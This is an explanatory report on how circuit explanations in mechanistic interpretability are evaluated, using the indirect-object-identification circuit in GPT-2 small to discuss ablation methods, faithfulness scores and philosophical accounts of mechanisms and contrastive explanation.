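# Completeness, faithfulness and minimality as criteria for circuit explanations

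## Circuits, ablations and mechanisms

A circuit explanation is a claim that a small part of a neural network produces one particular behaviour. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to what the network does. A researcher who proposes a circuit usually has to argue that it reproduces the behaviour on its own (faithfulness), includes everything the network uses for the behaviour (completeness), and includes nothing that doesn't contribute to it (minimality). Philosophers of science have an older debate about mechanisms, mostly in biology. They disagree over how much of a mechanism a description must include before it explains anything, and over whether further detail makes an explanation better.

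### A network as a graph

Most published circuits come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the network assigns to it.

For each token in the text the network holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which begins as a fixed code for the token and its position. The vector then goes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

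new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives different weights to the tokens so far ("attends" to them) and copies information from those with the most weight. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model and the one that matters most here, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs (*MechRL*, 2026).

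Every component adds its output to the same total, so that output becomes part of the input to every later component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe how this makes the network a computational graph, in which the nodes are components and an edge joins two nodes if the output of one can contribute to the other. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the nodes and the edges between them) that someone claims is responsible for a particular behaviour.

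Researchers choose what counts as a node. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if one counts heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts individual MLP neurons. Some researchers prefer a third unit, the feature, which is a direction in the vector space that represents something meaningful. A circuit made of one kind of node may look nothing like a circuit for the same behaviour made of another.

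### What replaces the missing parts

A circuit defines a function from prompts to logits only when combined with a rule for replacing the contributions of components outside it. Each head in the circuit takes the whole residual stream as input, including those contributions, so running the circuit alone requires choosing what to put in their place. Leaving them out is also a choice of replacement, because it is the same as setting them to zero.

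Researchers call the replacement ablation, or knockout. Three versions are in common use, and an invented example shows how they differ. It borrows two prompts that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses to illustrate interventions, "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". In the example, a head writes the number 12 on the French prompt, 8 on the Italian one, and 10 on average over many similar prompts. A later component subtracts 10 from the head's output, leaving +2 for France and −2 for Italy. Researchers then run the French prompt with the head knocked out.

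- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of 12. The later component ends up with −10, a value that no real prompt of this kind would give it.
- Mean ablation puts in the average, 10. The later component ends up with 0, which favours neither country.
- Resampling ablation puts in the head's output on another prompt, here the 8 from the Italian one. The later component ends up with −2, an ordinary value that points to the wrong country.

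The invented case resembles the actual objection to zero ablation, which is that later parts of a network may rely on the average output of an earlier part as a constant offset. Deleting that output then does damage that has little to do with the behaviour under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that an activation of zero has no special meaning. Mean ablation can set a head's output to a value the head never produces. If its possible outputs lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre. Rai and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer resampling. But a single resampled value depends on which other prompt was drawn, so a researcher has to repeat the run with many draws and average the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from mean ablation, which averages the activations first and then measures one effect.

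*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampling ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserve whatever is constant. In the invented case, both keep the head's output near 10, so any part of the network that depends only on the output being near 10 works as before.

In some experiments, the choice of replacement value makes no difference, though researchers cannot assume this in advance. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that had learned "off-by-one" addition, where every sum is one too high. Ablating a particular set of heads returned the model to ordinary addition on every test item, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt.

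### Indirect object identification

The standard example of a circuit, which this report uses from here on, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated the prompts by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects.

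They scored the network mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name over the wrong one. Rai and colleagues recommend this kind of measure because a component that raises both names equally has no effect on it. But it only measures the choice between the two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half of its probability went to other words, and the logit difference doesn't capture most of that.

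A person could solve the task in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the one that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out something like this procedure. They sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
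| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same job by another route, with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but push the output away from them |
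| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Move names when the regular Name Movers are gone |

The Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads correspond to the three steps. The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. The Negative Name Movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues guess that this may keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its value on a prompt containing different names, let the change travel only along chosen routes through the network, and measured how far the logit difference fell. This identified the Name Movers, then the heads that influence them, and so on back towards the input.

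Claims about what a head does need their own evidence, separate from the evidence that it belongs to the circuit. This evidence is good for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would write if they attended only to a given name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They acknowledge that the evidence for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads is thinner, and that they skipped several checks for lack of time.

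"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation for its knockouts, but averages over an unusual set of prompts. Every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is most of what is needed to solve the task. The paper therefore averages over prompts built from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

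The IOI circuit omits the MLPs, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task without them. The circuit's 26 heads make up 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position, a figure that doesn't count MLPs. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running when they tested both the circuit and the whole network. Knocking out all the MLPs except the first lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, which means that John gets a higher logit than the correct name. The IOI circuit is more accurately described as a proposal about which attention heads matter, given that everything else in the network keeps working.

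Wang and colleagues introduced all three criteria in one paper to check their own circuit. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole network. It is complete if the two still perform similarly when the same parts of the circuit are knocked out of both. It is minimal if every node in it makes a real difference to performance, even if only after certain other nodes are removed.

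Researchers still use these criteria, but the definitions have shifted slightly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues for its standards and treats completeness as necessity, meaning that the rest of the network should fail at the task when the circuit is removed. Removing the entire circuit is only one case of the original test, so a circuit could pass it and still fail other cases.

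### Mechanisms

Wang and colleagues present their circuit as an explanation of how GPT-2 small does the task. The most influential account of this sort of explanation in the philosophy of science is *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing condition. One of its examples is how a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, drifting and binding. Organisation matters because the signal would not get across if the same two cells were too far apart. For Machamer and colleagues, describing the mechanism for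 a phenomenon is the same as explaining the phenomenon.

Other philosophers have defined "mechanism" differently. Some refer to causal laws, and some do not require a mechanism to work regularly. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal definition that many now accept, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it.

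The IOI circuit fits either definition fairly well. The heads are the parts, and attending, copying and inhibiting are their activities. The edges of the graph and the order of the layers give the organisation, from the prompt to the logits. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that the field as a whole seeks what philosophers call mechanistic explanations. They draw on Kästner and Crook (2023), who in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* urge AI researchers to adopt the strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, lists circuits beside neurons and layers as components of a mechanism, which would make a circuit one part of the explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues treat the circuit as nearly all of it.

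If circuits are mechanisms, or parts of them, philosophers' questions about mechanisms apply to them too. Machamer and colleagues hold that a complete description of a mechanism runs from start to finish without gaps, and that an arrow in a diagram leaves a gap if nobody can say what activity it represents. The IOI circuit has such arrows. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads use the Induction Heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", but did not investigate how this works. Ablation would not have exposed this gap, because the result of a knockout experiment depends only on which heads are in the circuit. The circuit would score the same on all three criteria even if Wang and colleagues had misdescribed what all 26 heads do.

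The encyclopedia entry adds that the phenomenon determines the boundaries of its mechanism, because a part belongs if it is relevant to that phenomenon. So the phenomenon has to be stated before asking whether any parts are missing or superfluous. For IOI, it might be the preference for Mary over John, the 49% probability of the right name, or the fact that the network produces a name at all. A set of heads that accounts for the preference may not account for the other two.

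Relevance can also be too weak a test. Li and Subramani used automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five language models, then knocked out each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy. With one of their two methods, and with heads and whole MLPs as the nodes, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit (5.4 points with the other method). The circuits mattered to their tasks, in most cases a good deal, but largely because they shared components that matter to every task. It is hard to see how such a circuit could explain how a network does addition in particular. If a behaviour can depend on components that do so little to explain it, we need to know how much of the behaviour a circuit must account for, and how exactly the behaviour must be stated, before it counts as explained.

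## Faithfulness: whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour

Researchers use faithfulness to search for circuits as well as to judge the ones they find, so a good deal depends on what the score measures. Wang and colleagues built theirs on the logit difference. They ran the circuit alone on IOI prompts, with its complement ablated, and averaged the results:

F(C) = average over prompts of (logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name), with only the circuit C running

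F(M) is the same average for M, the whole network. Faithfulness is the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46. This is 13% of F(M), which is 3.56, and Wang and colleagues say the circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance. They also built a simpler circuit for comparison and gave it a "faithfulness score of 0.1". This wording is easy to misread because a lower score means a smaller gap, so the simpler circuit is more faithful than the 26-head circuit, though less complete.

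### Ratios

Many later papers, among them *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), report a ratio instead:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, the network with everything ablated. Subtracting its score matters because even a fully ablated network may favour the right answer, and that preference shouldn't count towards the circuit's faithfulness. Suppose the network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 2. The circuit has 75% of the network's score but accounts for only half of the network's improvement over the empty circuit.

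The 87% figure includes no such correction. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, applied one to the same 26 heads on newly generated prompts and got 95.6% with mean ablation and 64.4% with resampling. This gap fits an earlier finding by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, that such scores depend heavily on the ablation method.

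The ratio can also exceed 100%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 heads that did better than the intact network when the researchers ablated all the other heads at the query position. On IOI, circuits from one automated method that Zhang and colleagues tested reached 148.6% under mean ablation. A circuit can outperform its network by omitting parts that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| counts an overshoot as an error. But some researchers only require a circuit to recover a minimum share of the network's performance, such as the 80% in *GKnow* (2026), and an overshoot passes that test.

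### What an average hides

Both formulas average over prompts before they compare the circuit with the network, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Here are invented scores on two prompts, with the empty circuit at 0:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Circuit | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Circuit as a share of the network | 50% | 300% | 100% (ratio of the averages) |

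The gap between the average scores is 0 and their ratio is 100%, so the circuit gets a perfect result on either formula. Yet it has half the network's preference for the right answer on the first prompt and three times its preference on the second. Other ways of averaging the same numbers give different results. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) calculates the ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios, which gives 175% here. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 2, which is large compared with the network's average score of 2.5.

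Something like this happens with the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small picks the wrong one of the two names on 884 prompts in 100,000. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the circuit's 26 heads, under mean ablation, made the same choice as the network. The two agreed on 99.5% of the prompts that the network got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit usually gave the right answer where the network failed. Overall agreement was still almost 99% because the network makes so few errors.

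Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the circuit was missing. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position, which raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the prompts that the network got right by 0.41 percentage points. The additions restored some information about the object being given. The larger circuit newly reproduced an error on 137 prompts, and on 107 of these it went back to the right name when they replaced its information about the object (a bone, say) with information about a snack. So GPT-2 small's choice between Mary and John sometimes depends on what John is giving, which the three-step procedure doesn't allow for. Whether this is a fault in the explanation depends on what it is meant to explain. The original circuit may explain how the network succeeds at IOI and still leave out part of how it handles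 IOI prompts.

Ratios on single prompts can also mislead. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied circuits that have a good average ratio but terrible ratios on individual prompts. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, the ratio was within 0.27 of its ideal value of 1 for a circuit of 31 edges, but about 80 away from it for a larger circuit. They trace most such cases to the denominator. If the network scores 0.1 on a prompt and the circuit 0.6, the ratio is 600%, although the two differ by only half a point. On the first prompt in the table above, the ratio looks better, at 50%, but the difference is four times as large. Across prompts, Wu and colleagues found the worst ratios where the network's own score was close to zero, and the raw differences there tended to be small. They regard the variation as largely benign.

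That explains the 300% in the invented table more easily than the missing errors, because Zhang and colleagues counted answers and so had no denominator to distort the result. Networks tend to make errors where the margin between answers is narrow and a slight disturbance could change the outcome, so they compared errors with correct answers that the network had reached by equally narrow margins. Some of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the IOI circuits still reproduced errors less well than correct answers under every setting in the main comparison.

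Wu and colleagues are more cautious about averaging over templates. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the templates fell into two groups. Circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. Templates also made a difference on IOI. An average over fifteen templates may therefore describe a mixture of several circuits.

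### Two senses of "faithful"

Faithfulness also has a more demanding sense than a match between the circuit's output and the network's. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on correct answers supplied by people, because a model's wrong predictions need interpreting as much as its right ones. F(C) relies on such answers because it measures how strongly the circuit prefers the name that people count as correct. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting how often the circuit agrees with the network's own choices.

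Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give separate names to two senses of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, which they attribute to Wang and colleagues, requires the explanation and the model to produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own.

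Two rules for solving IOI show the difference:

- Rule A: output the name that occurs only once.
- Rule B: output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

Both rules give "Mary" on every ordinary IOI prompt, so a system that follows rule A and one that follows rule B are perfectly faithful to each other in the behavioural sense. But the first has to keep track of which names have occurred before, while the second has to work out which name is the subject. Comparing their outputs on more prompts of the same kind will never reveal this internal difference.

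A different kind of prompt might distinguish rule A from rule B. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. Rule B still gives "Mary", but rule A, which excludes repeated names, has no name left to output. GPT-2 small gave John the higher logit on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length doesn't explain the increase. This is decent evidence that the network relies on detecting repeated names, as the circuit explanation claims, and the 87% score on ordinary prompts could not have provided it. Wang and colleagues are still cautious, because on the altered prompts the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover.

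Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition applies fairly directly to a circuit, because running a circuit produces activations. One can compare what each head writes when everything outside the circuit is ablated with what it writes in the intact network. The definition is harder to apply to the three-step procedure in words, because someone would first have to specify which vector, at which layer, stands for "John is repeated". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness the stronger condition. An explanation that matches the network at every stage also matches its output. Circuit researchers usually measure the output but want to draw conclusions about the intermediate stages.

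### From the output to the computation

That inference needs something like the following premises.

1. On the test prompts, the circuit's average score is close to the network's.
2. If the averages are close, the circuit and the network give the same answer on nearly every prompt.
3. The circuit's components do the same thing when the complement is ablated as they do in the intact network.
4. If those components are enough to produce the answer, they are what the intact network uses to produce it.

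The conclusion is that the intact network produces the behaviour by means of the circuit's computation.

Much of the research Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed relies on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. With that assumption, one could go from matching answers to the conclusion without premises 3 and 4. They report the assumption without defending it, and it is false as a general claim, since rules A and B are a counterexample. Still, there is more reason to think that a circuit shares the network's reasoning process than that most imitations do, because a circuit consists of the network's own components with their own weights. A separately built model that copies the network's answers may have nothing in common with it inside. Premises 3 and 4 state what would have to be true for this advantage to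 support the conclusion.

We can test the first premise by measurement once we have chosen an ablation method. For IOI prompts, the second premise holds well enough when the network answers correctly but fails when it answers incorrectly.

The fourth fails if the network contains more than one set of components that could produce the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness, defined as the existence of two different circuits that both come within a fixed tolerance of the network on the same task. If two such circuits have little in common, we can't tell from their scores which one the network uses, or whether it uses both. *GKnow* reports that a circuit extracted for predicting gender from stereotypes got a higher faithfulness score on predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit extracted for that task. A high score evidently doesn't show that a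 circuit is specific to the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

The third premise is the most awkward, because the ablation that isolates a circuit also changes the inputs to its components. A head may respond to the replacement values in ways it never would in normal operation. Ablation could then make a circuit score too high, or make the true mechanism score too low.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

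Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change in conditions context distortion. They asked whether it could lead a faithfulness score to prefer the worse of two circuits. (Several of them also worked on the study of missing errors.)

They used fourteen tasks. Four have published circuits in normally trained language models: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year), Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly artificial transformers whose mechanisms are known in advance.

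Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. The first was a standard faithfulness score, the KL divergence between the circuit's and the network's probabilities for all possible outputs on 100 validation prompts. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They computed this score under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. They measured the second score, Q, only under resampling, on 100 fresh prompts. Q was the percentage of answers where the circuit agreed with the network, including when the network was wrong. For Greater-Than, Q was instead the percentage of valid years.

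Q decided which circuit of a pair was the better one. Geng and colleagues say that the faithfulness score misranks a pair when

Q(better) > Q(worse), but faithfulness(worse) > faithfulness(better)

They compared only circuits of equal size. Otherwise a circuit might have lower Q simply because it kept fewer components.

The first experiment started from the known circuit for each task and, without a search algorithm, replaced some of its components with the same number from outside the circuit. The replacements ranged from a single component to three quarters of the circuit, and every edited circuit was kept, however badly it performed. Under resampling, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, which is about chance level. In the misranked pairs,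 the circuit that zero ablation favoured had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. On IOI, mean ablation did worse than zero ablation, with a rate of 24.7% compared with 19.5%, while the rate under resampling was 6.1%.

The second experiment used circuits from four automated discovery methods. Each method ran 30 times on each task and had to return a circuit the same size as the known one. The table gives the results for the four ordinary language-model tasks, with resampling throughout. The last column is the average difference in Q within the misranked pairs.

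| Method | How it chooses connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes) | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | Does the same, but averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | Removes connections one by one if the output barely changes | 20.6% | 0.87 |
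| Edge-SP | Learns by optimisation which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 |

The score therefore picked the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, though the resulting loss in accuracy was fairly small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 fresh prompts with three different replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point means three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference for calling one circuit better, and some of the pairs they count as misranked must be close to ties. The misranking rates were similar when they scored the circuits by logit difference (16.4% over all four methods) or by difference in probability (17.6%), so the use of KL divergence does not explain the errors.

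To find out whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the second experiment. In each pair, the circuits differed by at least half a point of Q, and the score misordered them on both the validation prompts and the fresh ones. They then reran the circuits, but on some of the connections outside the circuit they restored the signal that the intact network produces for that prompt, leaving the other replacements in place. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, restoring between 5% and 80% of the available groups. A pair counted as repaired only if a selection that corrected the order on the validation prompts also corrected it on the fresh ones.

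They repaired 96 of the 100. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the missing inputs to a single component. With fifty attempts, some repairs could have succeeded by chance, although the check on fresh prompts should remove most of these. Geng and colleagues themselves raise the more serious concern that a restored signal may give the circuit information it could not have computed. Still, neither circuit changed between the two runs, so their original order must have depended partly on the inputs they received under ablation. Premise 3 assumes that these inputs make no difference.

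It is harder to say how far the rankings were wrong, because Q is itself measured under one kind of ablation, resampling. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits. Blaming zero ablation requires a separate reason to trust resampling, and InterpBench provides some evidence. Under resampling, its known mechanisms agree with their networks on at least 97% of answers, as they should. On one of its tasks, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited version, with an average loss of 61 points. The known mechanism has a Q of 99.9% there, so a loss that large is only possible if zero ablation usually favoured the edited version. But resampling has problems of its own. The published Docstring circuit has a Q of just 34%, and it is unclear whether the circuit or the test is at fault.

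The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% can be doubted for a different reason. Both scores behind them used resampling, but one compared whole probability distributions and the other compared only the final answers. Geng and colleagues accept that these comparisons can rank circuits differently, because a tiny shift in probabilities may change the answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a large shift elsewhere may not change it. They also accept that a circuit with a high Q may have the wrong mechanism. Both scores measure only outputs, so checking premise 3 directly would require comparing what each component writes under ablation with what it writes in the intact network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition does.

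## How the choice of ablation fixes what is being explained

Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue that there is often no correct method until researchers have decided what task the circuit is supposed to perform. They came to this view by rescoring published circuits with small changes to the test, and by studying a tiny network whose algorithm they knew in advance.

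### Six choices

On their analysis, an ablation method consists of six choices.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads, neurons or features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, single edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, a mean, or the output on another prompt | Mean |
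| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies | Those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt | Remove |
| Target | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

They compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The direction of patching and the components it targets affect what an experiment tests. Suppose a researcher runs the network on a prompt with three unrelated names and inserts the circuit's outputs from the original prompt, to see whether the preference for Mary returns. The inserted outputs pass to every later component, including those outside the circuit, which may help restore the preference. If the researcher instead runs the original prompt and ablates the components outside the circuit, information specific to that prompt can reach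 the output only through the circuit.

Miller and colleagues retested the 26-head IOI circuit under several ablation methods. They scored it by its logit difference as a percentage of the full network's, so a circuit that gives John, the wrong name, the higher logit scores below zero. Wang and colleagues' method had given 87%, but other methods gave scores above 100% and below 0%.

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
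- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes.
- Ignoring the circuit's distinctions between token positions lowered the score.
- Averaging over more three-name prompts raised it steadily. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
- The circuit did better on prompts that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John".

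Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their claim most closely. The median score under that test was well over 100%, which is odd because ablating edges removes more than ablating nodes does. It also cuts connections between the circuit's own heads if the hypothesis doesn't include them. Presumably some of those connections work against the right answer. Miller and colleagues point out that scores like these would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to choose different edges.

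Scores also varied widely between prompts when the method stayed the same. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are probably the largely harmless kind that Wu and colleagues traced to near-zero network scores. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss that way, because GPT-2 small usually scores the right name well above the wrong one. Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average, and they count a low spread as one mark of a good circuit.

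### An edge that belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation

One method could still be right and the others mistaken. To investigate this, Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The network's algorithm is therefore known in advance, without any training.

One of their two programs computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The network uses only one MLP followed by one attention head. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the head, which uses it only for the position of each character in the sequence.

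Zero ablation of this edge destroys position information that the head needs, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces the edge's signal with the signal from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x. The third character of that input is also in third place, so the position information stays the same. The output doesn't change, so under resampling the edge does not belong to the circuit.

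Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this network to test three automated search methods. Their reference circuit was defined by zero ablation and so included the edge, but the methods searched by resampling (or an approximation to it) and failed to recover the full circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared all three with the reference circuit for resampling, which all three recovered perfectly.

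Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit unless one also specifies the ablation method and the metric. The example is tiny, but the conclusion applies more widely, because any component whose output is the same on every prompt will drop out of a circuit under resampling, however much the network depends on it.

The IOI circuit would lose heads in the same way with a different replacement prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. This prompt is identical to the original up to the comma. Components in GPT-2 small receive information only from the current and earlier tokens, so everything they compute in the first clause is the same for both prompts. That includes the output of the Previous Token Heads, which act at the word after the first "John". These heads qualify for the circuit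 when the replacement prompt has three unrelated names, but they would not qualify here because resampling their output would have no effect.

### What later research adds

Researchers have not settled on one method since. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation of nodes, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* resamples edges. Li and Subramani use zero ablation for their main results and repeat the main experiments with mean ablation.

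Miller and colleagues warned that a different test might lead researchers to a fundamentally different algorithm. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined this in protein language models, which treat a chain of amino acids much as other models treat text. It compared four ways of altering the input on a task that required recognising repeated segments. Circuits found with one of them, based on a standard table of amino-acid substitutions, lay largely inside the circuits found with the others. The paper concludes that the choice of alteration affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

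The older *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) similarly found that adding random noise to a prompt and swapping words for similar ones picked out different heads on IOI, but that every head either technique found was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The techniques missed important heads, including the Name Movers. The results of both studies look more like partial views of one mechanism than like rival mechanisms, which makes the warning about different algorithms less alarming. They don't affect the Tracr argument. We should expect circuits to fit inside one another if some replacements hold more of the network's activity constant than others do.

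### Contrastive explanation

Philosophers have long noticed that the same fact can call for different explanations. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* gives the example of Adam eating the apple. "Because he was hungry" may explain why he ate it rather than leaving it on the tree, but not why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. On this view, an explanandum is a fact together with a set of alternatives that did not come true, and explaining the fact means, roughly, showing why it came true rather than any of them. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) adds that causes which explain a fact against one alternative will not in general explain it against another.

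Carl Craver and David Kaplan apply this to mechanisms. According to Kohár's *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (2018), they hold that a phenomenon P has a mechanism only relative to some contrast P′. The mechanism's parts are those that turn P into P′ when changed. Craver and Kaplan's norm of completeness for explanations is also relative to a contrast.

Miller and colleagues come close to this idea at the end of their paper. They recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to anyone who wants to take that for granted. They don't mention contrastive explanation, and Craver and Kaplan were not writing about circuits, so connecting contrastive explanation to the choice of ablation is an interpretation that neither group has endorsed. However, it helps to explain why the scores disagree.

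Two parts of the test fix the explanandum for IOI. The logit difference supplies the contrast, because it compares Mary with John and ignores every other word. The replacement prompts determine what the explanation may take for granted. A name is the natural next word in all of Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts, so their average preserves that information and the circuit doesn't have to supply it. The question is then:

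Why Mary rather than John, given that a name is due?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, stresses that a contrast is an alternative outcome, whereas an altered prompt is an alternative cause. The three-name prompts, for example, don't indicate John as the answer. The connection between prompt and contrast is closer with a single replacement prompt, because the network's answer to that prompt can serve as the contrast.

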